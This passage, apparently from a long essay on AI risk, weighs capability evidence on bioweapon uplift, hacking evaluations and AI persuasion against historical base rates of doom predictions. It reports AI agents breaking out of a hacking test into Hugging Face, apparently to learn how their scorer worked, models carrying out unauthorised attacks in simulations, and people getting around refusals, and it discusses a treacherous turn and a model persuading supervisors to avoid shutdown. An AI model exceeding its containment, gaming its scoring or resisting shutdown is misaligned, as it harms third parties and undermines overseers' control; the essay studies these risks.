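The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned in the same way. One of their main complaints was that the case for AI risk consisted of long chains of theory with few real examples, and they doubted such chains predicted the future well. They said they would take the risk more seriously if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities of the kind theorists had described. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no sign of those abilities.

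## Arguments about risk from specific capabilities

Advocates of a slowdown often reply to critics that they are warning about what a system with a given ability could do, and that people should judge the warning by testing for the ability, whatever year it arrives. AI companies reason in a similar way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework lists areas in which a model's abilities could be dangerous, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, harmful persuasion and AI that improves itself, and requires OpenAI to test its models before release.

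So far, tests have supported the warnings about hacking much better than those about amateurs making viruses. In persuasion and loss of control, the dangerous ability or behaviour has appeared, but the harm has been small.

### The form of the claim

A conditional risk claim has this general form:

*If a model can do X, and safeguard Y is missing, then harm Z has probability p.*

An invented example of such an argument is "If a model can break into well-protected networks unaided, and nothing stops criminals from using it, there is a 20% chance each year of an attack that shuts down a country's banks." Different evidence counts against each part of this claim.

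| Part of the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model can do X | It fails realistic tests even when skilled testers give it time and tools |
| Safeguard Y is missing | Determined attackers cannot get round the safeguard, or some other defence would stop them |
| Harm Z would follow | People use such models without the safeguard for years and the harm does not happen |
| The probability is p | The harm happens much more or less often than p implies |

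If a model fails the test for X, the claim doesn't yet apply to that model, but it could still be true of a later one. This is fair as long as the advocate has said in advance what X is and how to test for it, though critics may find it slippery. "Able to complete this 32-step attack on a network" is specific enough to test, but "dangerously capable AI" is too vague.

Safeguards make it harder to judge forecasts of harm. If a company releases a model with strong safeguards and nothing bad happens, either the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. Researchers can only tell which by testing the model with its safeguards switched off, somewhere it can do no damage.

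The claim that a capability will cause harm takes the longest to check. Testing for the capability itself usually takes weeks or months, but if the chance of a major attack were 20% a year, there would still be about a 41% chance of four years without one. Nobody can test what an AI that outperforms everyone would do, so researchers have to test weaker models and extrapolate from the results.

### Help with biological weapons

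Biosecurity researchers worry that chatbots could teach people with no training to make a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out the model giving such people significant help, so Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the best test so far in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

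The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, which avoided the usual difficulty of telling whether a model is harmless or just well guarded.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

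This failed forecast was about a capability, so it bears on the danger more directly than a wrong date for AGI would. But it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further in almost every stage of the work. Those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days earlier.

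After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was about 1.3 and the top of the range was 2.35, just above the panel's forecast of 2.25. The panel's clearest mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed, with or without AI.

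Some people thought the trial showed that the models of 2025 were not good enough yet. Others thought it showed the importance of tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn only by practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it helps to watch someone do the work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, concentrated on a task that began with choosing materials from a stock list, a step that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the people with AI seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had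 actually used the right materials and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original figures implied.

The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Their explanation is plausible, but SecureBio's staff have long worried about this danger, and the people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Better advice on paper does not prove that a beginner with a 2026 model would succeed in a laboratory.

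A second experiment suggests how much more AI can help with written problems than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had comparable expert scores. Many of the models were the same ones that had helped Active Site's participants little in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the companies' safeguards.

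Several SecureBio scientists think people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent biological misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. This is a reasonable warning against treating inexperience as a permanent defence. But about 95% of Active Site's participants failed, even with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials.

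Developers' latest reports raise more concern about experts than about beginners. Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model, released in June 2026, as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

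Outsiders have not been able to settle these judgements. MCNAIR, a research group, reviewed the decision on a later version, Mythos 5.1, and asked Anthropic to develop new tests with outside experts and commission independent assessments. The newest automated test the group knew of for the higher threshold was from May.

Another developer, Reflection, reached a more reassuring conclusion from weaker evidence. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which novices used either Reflection's model or a rival's to write plans for recreating a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But the sample was small, one result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models.

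The emphasis on experts has some independent support, though it could look like a retreat by advocates after the warning about beginners did badly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, similarly says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report on the debate, that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it.

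Evidence of actual harm is scarce. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found five cases of researchers trying to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, and that some had got around its refusals. Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project of its own.

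The claim that chatbots would soon let untrained people make viruses was wrong, or at least unsupported, for the models of mid-2025. The question is still open for the models of late 2026 because nobody has reported a comparable trial with them. The claim about trained people is more plausible but has less public evidence.

### Cyberattacks

Warnings about hacking have held up much better. In late 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level in its framework. A model at that level can break into well-defended systems through flaws nobody else knows about, or meaningfully help with stealthy attacks on companies and industrial plants. Less than a year later, the company was assessing whether a model had reached "Critical", the next level up.

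The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, partly by giving them short hacking puzzles. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps in order. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the same version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before.

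The simulations are easier than many real targets. AISI says they have no staff defending the network, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. So the results show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help, but not that it could do so against a well-defended bank.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had run more tests and announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

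Critics have pointed out since GPT-2 that a company may be advertising its product when it calls it frighteningly powerful. But the rating also committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards, and outside tests support the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges, and Irregular is less independent than AISI because it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

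On the evidence, the claim about ability has come true. The claim about harm is still mostly untested, partly because companies limit what their best models will do for the public. Those limits may not protect anyone for long. In 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability. It later measured smaller gaps, but warns that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

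If somebody releases a downloadable model as good as Astra, criminals will be able to use it without OpenAI's safeguards, but by then defenders will have had months to use similar models to find and repair flaws. An advocate of slowing development who expects such a release to lead to disaster could predict now how much damage it would cause in the first year or two. If it caused very little, the claim about harm would lose much of its support, even though the claim about the model's abilities had been right.

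### Persuasion

Before the 2024 elections, many officials and researchers feared that cheap AI propaganda and fake videos would mislead voters on a large scale. Some fakes did circulate, but researchers have not shown that they decided any major election. Meta said afterwards that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's main elections. That figure covers only what the fact-checkers noticed on Meta's platforms, but it is far less than people had feared.

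The earlier warnings also assumed more persuasive ability than the models had. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that previous research found early AI systems no more persuasive, on average, than human communicators. In their own experiments, newer systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text-based conversations.

The data cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation, and competed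 for prizes of up to £1,000.

AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. None of the 318 estimates of individual persuaders' ability exceeded the AI average. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they were still about 4 points behind it.

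The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

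In another experiment, AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. So the effect extends to at least one decision involving real money, though the amount was very small.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

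A campaign would also struggle to get voters to spend 14 minutes talking to its chatbot, because unlike the people in these experiments, they wouldn't have signed up and been paid. Hackenburg and colleagues think that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. The difficulty of reaching people may partly explain why the fears about 2024 were exaggerated, and it would still apply to much better models.

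AI now has the persuasive ability in text conversations that people feared in 2024, but the political harm they predicted for that year didn't happen, and nobody has measured it since. Mass opinion may be the wrong measure for advocates who worry about losing control of AI, because a model trying to avoid a shutdown would need to persuade only a few supervisors, perhaps for an afternoon. The effect right after a conversation therefore matters more than any effect that remains months later. Supervisors would presumably be harder to persuade than the paid participants in these experiments, especially if they expected the attempt, but none of the participants was in that position.

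### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, the closest thing so far to a real example of lost control. The incident closely fits the form of a conditional claim, since the agents could hack, the barriers meant to contain them were inadequate, and a company that had nothing to do with the test was harmed. By Amodei's account, the harm was minimal.

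METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident, along with Astra's possible Critical rating, as a reason to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment work and containment.

Advocates can fairly say they had warned of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety published ten months before the break-in, describes "specification gaming", in which a system finds an unexpected way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task. The chapter lists it among the ways an AI could do harm without anyone intending it. On this reading, the same behaviour in a system better at hacking, or with access to something more dangerous than a website for AI models, would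 have been a disaster.

The break-in can also be read as a failure of engineering. MIT Technology Review's *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026) describes the model responsible as defective because its training had gone wrong, not as too clever. The article asks whether the company heads who called for a slowdown wanted to reduce the risk or to deal with a crisis at their own companies, and suggests that a slowdown would mainly give them time to fix their internal problems. On this reading, the break-in is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because it involved a badly trained model in a badly built enclosure.

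The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Advocates have argued for years that training can go wrong in ways developers don't notice until the system does something harmful, so a "badly trained" model is what they feared. The important disagreement is whether developers can reliably find and fix such faults as models become more capable. If they can, the incident was a damaging mistake that developers learned from, but if faults keep returning in new forms and the models are better at hacking each time, the advocates' worry is justified.

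Later evidence somewhat supports the worry. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The result would be surprising if the trouble in July had been a one-off fault in one model. But a more capable model can also complete attacks that an earlier one would have abandoned, so a higher rate doesn't prove a stronger tendency to misbehave. AISI has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in one of its own routine hacking tests, which suggests that OpenAI is not the only organisation with containment problems.

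OpenAI says that since the July break-in it has isolated models like Astra more strictly, monitored everything they do, including their written reasoning, and required a model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it internally. If these measures work for several generations of more capable models, sceptics will have good evidence that the break-in was a solvable engineering problem. Another break-in despite the measures would be better evidence for the advocates than the first one was, because nobody could blame it on a lack of precautions.

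The incident provides much less evidence about the more frightening possibility, which Grey and Segerie call a "treacherous turn". In that scenario, a system behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour helps it survive, and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. During a test in July, the agents misbehaved in order to find out about their score. Nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that they were waiting until they were stronger or seeking lasting power.

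### From small harms to extinction

The biggest gap in the advocates' argument is between the harms that have happened, or that tests make plausible, and the end of humanity. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, but allows an eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. The break-in at Hugging Face was far less severe than either.

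Evidence so far supports only part of Carlsmith's argument, described earlier. The incidents of 2026 give weak support to his premise that systems which seek power in unintended ways may be easier to build than well-behaved ones, because it's unclear whether the agents sought power in his sense. The incidents fall far short of the enormous damage in his next premise, and no experiment on current models tests the step after that, in which nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.

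The evidence is also strongest for hacking, which has the weakest connection to extinction. Models are clearly becoming good at it, and a cyberattack could do enormous damage, but it is hard to see how one alone could kill everyone. An engineered pandemic is a more obvious route to mass death, but the best laboratory trial found that models gave beginners little help. An advocate who cites AISI's hacking results as evidence of extinction risk has to explain how hacking would lead to extinction, and support that explanation separately.

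One of the two main replies from advocates of slowing AI development is that abilities are growing quickly, so today's small harms come from systems much weaker than the ones they fear. AISI reads METR's results as implying that the length of software task that models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The reply is reasonable, but defences grow too. A small disaster tends to prompt people to prevent a large one, as OpenAI's new rules illustrate. Several of the worried forecasters in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates for much the same reason, after governments began to pay attention.

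The other reply is that nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards, so it makes no sense to wait for direct evidence of one. Grey and Segerie use this point to argue for acting early to prevent such disasters. It's a good argument for acting on a modest probability, but it can't establish what the probability is. Two people could agree on every test result above and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and 20%, because they expect different things from systems that don't yet exist.

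Much of the case for testing AI does not depend on the risk of extinction. Prospect lists dangers that AI already poses, or soon could, without being powerful enough to wipe out humanity. They include the disruption of essential internet services and, less certainly, help with bioweapons. A government could require hacking tests and laboratory trials because of these dangers alone, but it would be harder to justify a long halt to AI development on the same grounds.

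### When claims about capabilities fail

Moving from dates to capabilities gives critics new predictions to check, and advocates have got some wrong. The forecasts for the Active Site trial were too high, and fears about the 2024 elections were overstated. The Future Society, in setting its lowest compute limit, and perhaps OpenAI, in its caution over GPT-2, also overestimated models' dangerous abilities. Advocates who ask to be judged on capabilities instead of dates have to accept that these errors count against them.

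Some forecasts have underestimated AI, however, including those surveyed for 2025 on how well it would do at professional hacking problems. People seem to have overestimated how much AI would help beginners with physical work and underestimated how good it would become at work done entirely on a computer. That pattern is a reason to give more weight to new warnings about software than to new ones about laboratories, at least until someone repeats the trial with newer models.

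Some capability claims are so cautious that they can hardly be proved wrong. A company that "cannot rule out" a danger is describing the limits of its own tests, which get worse as models improve. Once a model does well on every available test, no result could reassure the company. It may then apply safeguards by default, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, without having shown that the danger is real. This is often sensible, since waiting for proof could be worse, but neither critics nor advocates of a slowdown should count it as evidence of danger. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra was a claim of this kind, but its September announcement, made after further tests, was a positive claim that others can try to refute.

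Overstating an AI capability can weaken trust in later warnings, even when the underlying worry is right. Marcus fears that people who have heard too many exaggerated claims about today's AI will ignore the warning when AGI does arrive. His concern applies to capability claims at least as much as to predicted dates. Someone who reads that chatbots can help anyone build a bioweapon, and then reads about the trial, has good reason to trust the next warning less.

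Active Site's researchers handled this better than most. They registered their main measure before participants began work, and another team collected forecasts, so everyone could see whose forecasts were wrong and by how much. A company or campaigner could do the same for a threshold by stating in advance which result would lead them to relax a safeguard or withdraw a warning.

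## Earlier technological alarms as a base rate

Tests on current models can't settle how likely extinction is, so some critics turn to history. People have often predicted that technology was about to destroy civilisation, and it never has. A base rate is how often something happens across a group of similar cases. These critics put the base rate of technological doomsdays at zero, and think people should start from that rate when they judge a new prediction of doom.

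### The argument from history

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects confident predictions of catastrophe by eminent people. Between the world wars, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Soon after the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. By Mueller's account, the alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and AI is the only threat they have left.

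Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium explains how such fears spread. Scholars describe a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some then write vivid scenarios in which this happens within a decade or two, based on much looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original reasoning.

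The argument that critics draw from this history has three premises:

1. People expected many technologies to end civilisation.
2. None of them did.
3. Fear of AI belongs to the same class.

Therefore it deserves little credence.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes furthest, dismissing the idea that AI threatens humanity as "nonsense with no basis in fact". A more careful critic would say that societies seem to produce prophets of doom whether or not doom is near, so their existence is weak evidence that it is. Their fame doesn't add much, since Wells and Morgenthau were famous too. That is a good reason not to be swayed merely by the number of distinguished people who signed the extinction statement.

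### What people feared

There is little sign that anyone expected trains or electricity to end the world. The investor Sarah Guo said otherwise at the panel where Kevin Roose complained about crying wolf, claiming that everything "from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world at some point". Some Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain and drove passengers mad. In 1889 a telegraph worker died among New York's overhead wires in full public view, and people demanded that the companies bury the wires. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince the public that his rivals' alternating current was deadly. These alarms were all about injury or death for some of the people who used the technology or lived near it, and the New Yorkers were right about the wires.

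Landau-Taylor also contradicts Guo, although he is on the sceptical side. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, even while trains and electric light were changing everyday life. The closest was the "coal question", a worry that industry would collapse when the coal ran out, which hardly reached the public. The reference class of failed doomsdays therefore covers about a century and a few dangers, chiefly modern war, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Nearly all the prophecies that Mueller quotes concern another great war, so they are closer to one alarm that many people repeated than to six separate ones.

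The prediction that the next war would end civilisation was partly right. Bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, much as people in the 1930s had feared, and Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Civilisation recovered, but the fear of bombing was reasonable.

A list of past panics also leaves out the warnings that came true, because people no longer think of them as panics. Doctors were right about asbestos and leaded petrol, and epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for years before 2020. None of these dangers threatened to end civilisation, so they don't refute the claim that no doomsday has arrived. But they show that a list of alarms "all of which have proven to be wrong", as CSIS puts it, is very weak evidence of how often alarms are wrong.

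### Famine, computers and the ozone layer

Critics' best precedent is *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book in which the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There were terrible famines that decade, but none on the scale he predicted. Others said in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support 4 billion people, and CSIS points out that it now has 8 billion.

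Ehrlich was a scientist who gave a date for disaster and supported it with what looked like simple arithmetic. He projected population forward but underestimated how fast farmers and plant breeders would raise yields. Someone who projects AI's abilities forward but assumes that defences will stay as they are would be making the same mistake. Ehrlich's defenders can't say that his warning averted the disaster, because he had said it was too late to do so and the breeders had started work long before his book. Fear of overpopulation, which many others shared, also did harm by helping to justify India's campaign of coerced sterilisation in the mid-1970s.

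The Y2K bug is a much worse precedent for the critics. Many programs stored years as two digits, so engineers expected computers to confuse 2000 with 1900. Some people feared that planes would crash and power grids would fail. Governments and companies spent billions on years of repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Historians still argue about how much of the work was necessary, because countries that did far less, such as Italy, also had few problems. But the fault was real, and engineers had repaired a lot of it. By the end of 1999 they were fairly confident of the result because they knew how to fix the fault, and nobody has a comparable fix for a misaligned superintelligence.

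It is easier to show that action mattered for the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage this part of the atmosphere, which blocks most ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to limit the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering. Landau-Taylor lists ozone damage, smog and dirty rivers among the problems that industrial society proved able to solve, but he also says that most wealthy countries made cleaning up pollution compulsory. Because governments acted to prevent the disaster, its absence is poor evidence that they could have ignored the warning.

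Mueller has a similar difficulty. To explain why nuclear war never came, he endorses a line from a New York Times editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". Slowdown advocates are asking society to decide to restrain AI.

The advocates can't take credit for every disaster that doesn't happen, though. To claim that a warning worked, they have to show which step towards the disaster people interrupted. This is simple for ozone, because companies stopped making the gases that deplete it.

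### Nuclear war and the rule of three

Nuclear war is the hardest precedent to classify. Existing weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, but no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war. How reassuring that is depends on how long the record is.

Suppose the chance of war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of *n* years in a row without war is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest risk that fits the record reasonably well is the one at which such a long peace would still have had a 5% chance:

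*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

If an event has not happened in *n* trials, its chance per trial is probably no higher than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so two rival powers have been able to fight a nuclear war for about 77 years. The rule gives a ceiling of about 3.9% on the annual risk of one. Morgenthau's certainty looks badly mistaken on this record, although he gave no date. But a true risk of 1% a year, which most people would consider intolerable, would have left a 46% chance of 77 years without a nuclear war. It would also mean a 63% chance of one in the next hundred years.

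The rule also takes no account of close calls. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was an error. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Such close calls suggest that the risk of nuclear war was higher than the absence of one implies, just as several near-collisions suggest that an airline is less safe than its crash-free record implies.

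Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, compare Kennedy's odds with humanity's long record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 67,000. By their own tests, it is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, as they suppose, then on Kennedy's odds the risk of extinction in 1962 alone would have been more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit.

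That comparison rests on one man's impression during a crisis and on a guess about what nuclear war would do. Landau-Taylor says experts have no widely accepted case that such a war would end civilisation. The best-known theory was nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun for years. But smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 did not rise as the models predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere sooner than expected. He may be right that the world would recover. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their ceiling covers only the dangers our ancestors faced. They caution that surviving volcanoes and asteroids for two hundred thousand years does not set a similar limit on the risk from weapons or AI.

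A critic can also apply the rule to alarms instead of years. Suppose there have been ten serious predictions of technological doom, all false, and AI is the eleventh. With so few cases, 3/*n* is a little too high, and the exact ceiling on the probability that the eleventh is true is 26%. Thirty false alarms would lower the ceiling to about 10%. About 300 would be needed to lower it to 1%, and nobody has a list of that many separate predictions.

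The real chance could be far below this ceiling. One traditional way to estimate it is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* trials without the event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next trial, or about 8% after ten false alarms. Sceptics can reasonably object that this starting point is far too generous to people who predict disaster. Someone who began by thinking such disasters very rare would end with a much lower figure, but their reassurance would come mostly from that initial belief and very little from the ten false alarms.

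### Can survivors trust the record?

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, argued that the survival of life on Earth is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because any observer would find that their planet had survived so far, however dangerous the universe was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that estimates of extinction risk based on past frequencies are systematically too low for the same reason.

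Suppose, for example, that each period of history has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and that life survives only one eruption in ten. Life mostly dies out on planets with many eruptions, so the survivors find eruptions in only about one period out of eleven. Their record understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If eruptions were that frequent and that deadly, life would rarely last long on any planet, so its survival here is strong evidence that they are rare. The two effects cancel out, and the observed frequency is a fair guide. Thomas imagines a Martian who has been watching the Earth and would have existed whatever happened here. She would take a long quiet record as evidence of low risk, and people on Earth should too, because they have the same information.

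Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, and Thomas admits that his answer depends on that debate. But the practical difference may be modest. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for the effect, and in their simplest model it raised their ceiling by less than a factor of two. The effect became severe only if they assumed that intelligent observers almost never evolve quickly, which they thought implausible.

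A long enough run of failed extinction forecasts supports the critics because it is evidence that the risk was low, even though nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

### What to compare AI with

A base rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate it. Critics often put fears about AI in the same class as the fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth.

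*The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that in 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven on Long Island, people worried that it might create black holes, and the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. Others feared it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into strange matter. Physicists answered in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In 2008 opponents went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

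Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic-ray collisions had already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC experimental programmes on Earth and about a billion on the Sun. The one serious objection was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists replied that very dense stars would have stopped even the fast ones, and those stars still exist.

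By the rule of three, a hundred thousand harmless trials put the chance that one collider programme would destroy the Earth below about 3 in 100,000, and the Sun's survival lowers that limit much further. The argument doesn't depend on our own survival, because we would also notice if distant stars kept disappearing. Most of the scientists who wrote the review worked at CERN and had an interest in the answer, but any physicist could check the calculation.

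Nobody can run this calculation for AI. No system that outperforms people at nearly everything has existed on Earth or anywhere else we can observe, so there have been zero trials and the upper bound on the risk is 100%. Experts are also divided about AI, whereas physicists overwhelmingly rejected the collider alarm. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are among those raising the alarm, and LeCun is among those who dismiss it. Ehrlich's alarm is a closer match than the collider alarm, because he was a scientist with a plausible mechanism and the support of many educated people.

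Slowdown advocates would choose a different reference class, the arrival of a more capable competitor. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. That precedent is alarming, but it also fits AI badly, because people design AI systems, can test them before release and have ways to switch them off, while Neanderthals had no such control over modern humans.

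Landau-Taylor doesn't deny that superhuman machines could be dangerous. He says people have had that idea at least since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), about a robot uprising, and that the advocates added the claim that such machines are coming soon. He objects to the jump from "possible" to "soon" and thinks the elaborate forecasts that support it are mostly guesswork. This challenges anyone who wants a slowdown this year because of a predicted date. It is much less of a challenge to Russell, who says his case doesn't depend on one.

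### How much weight the history can bear

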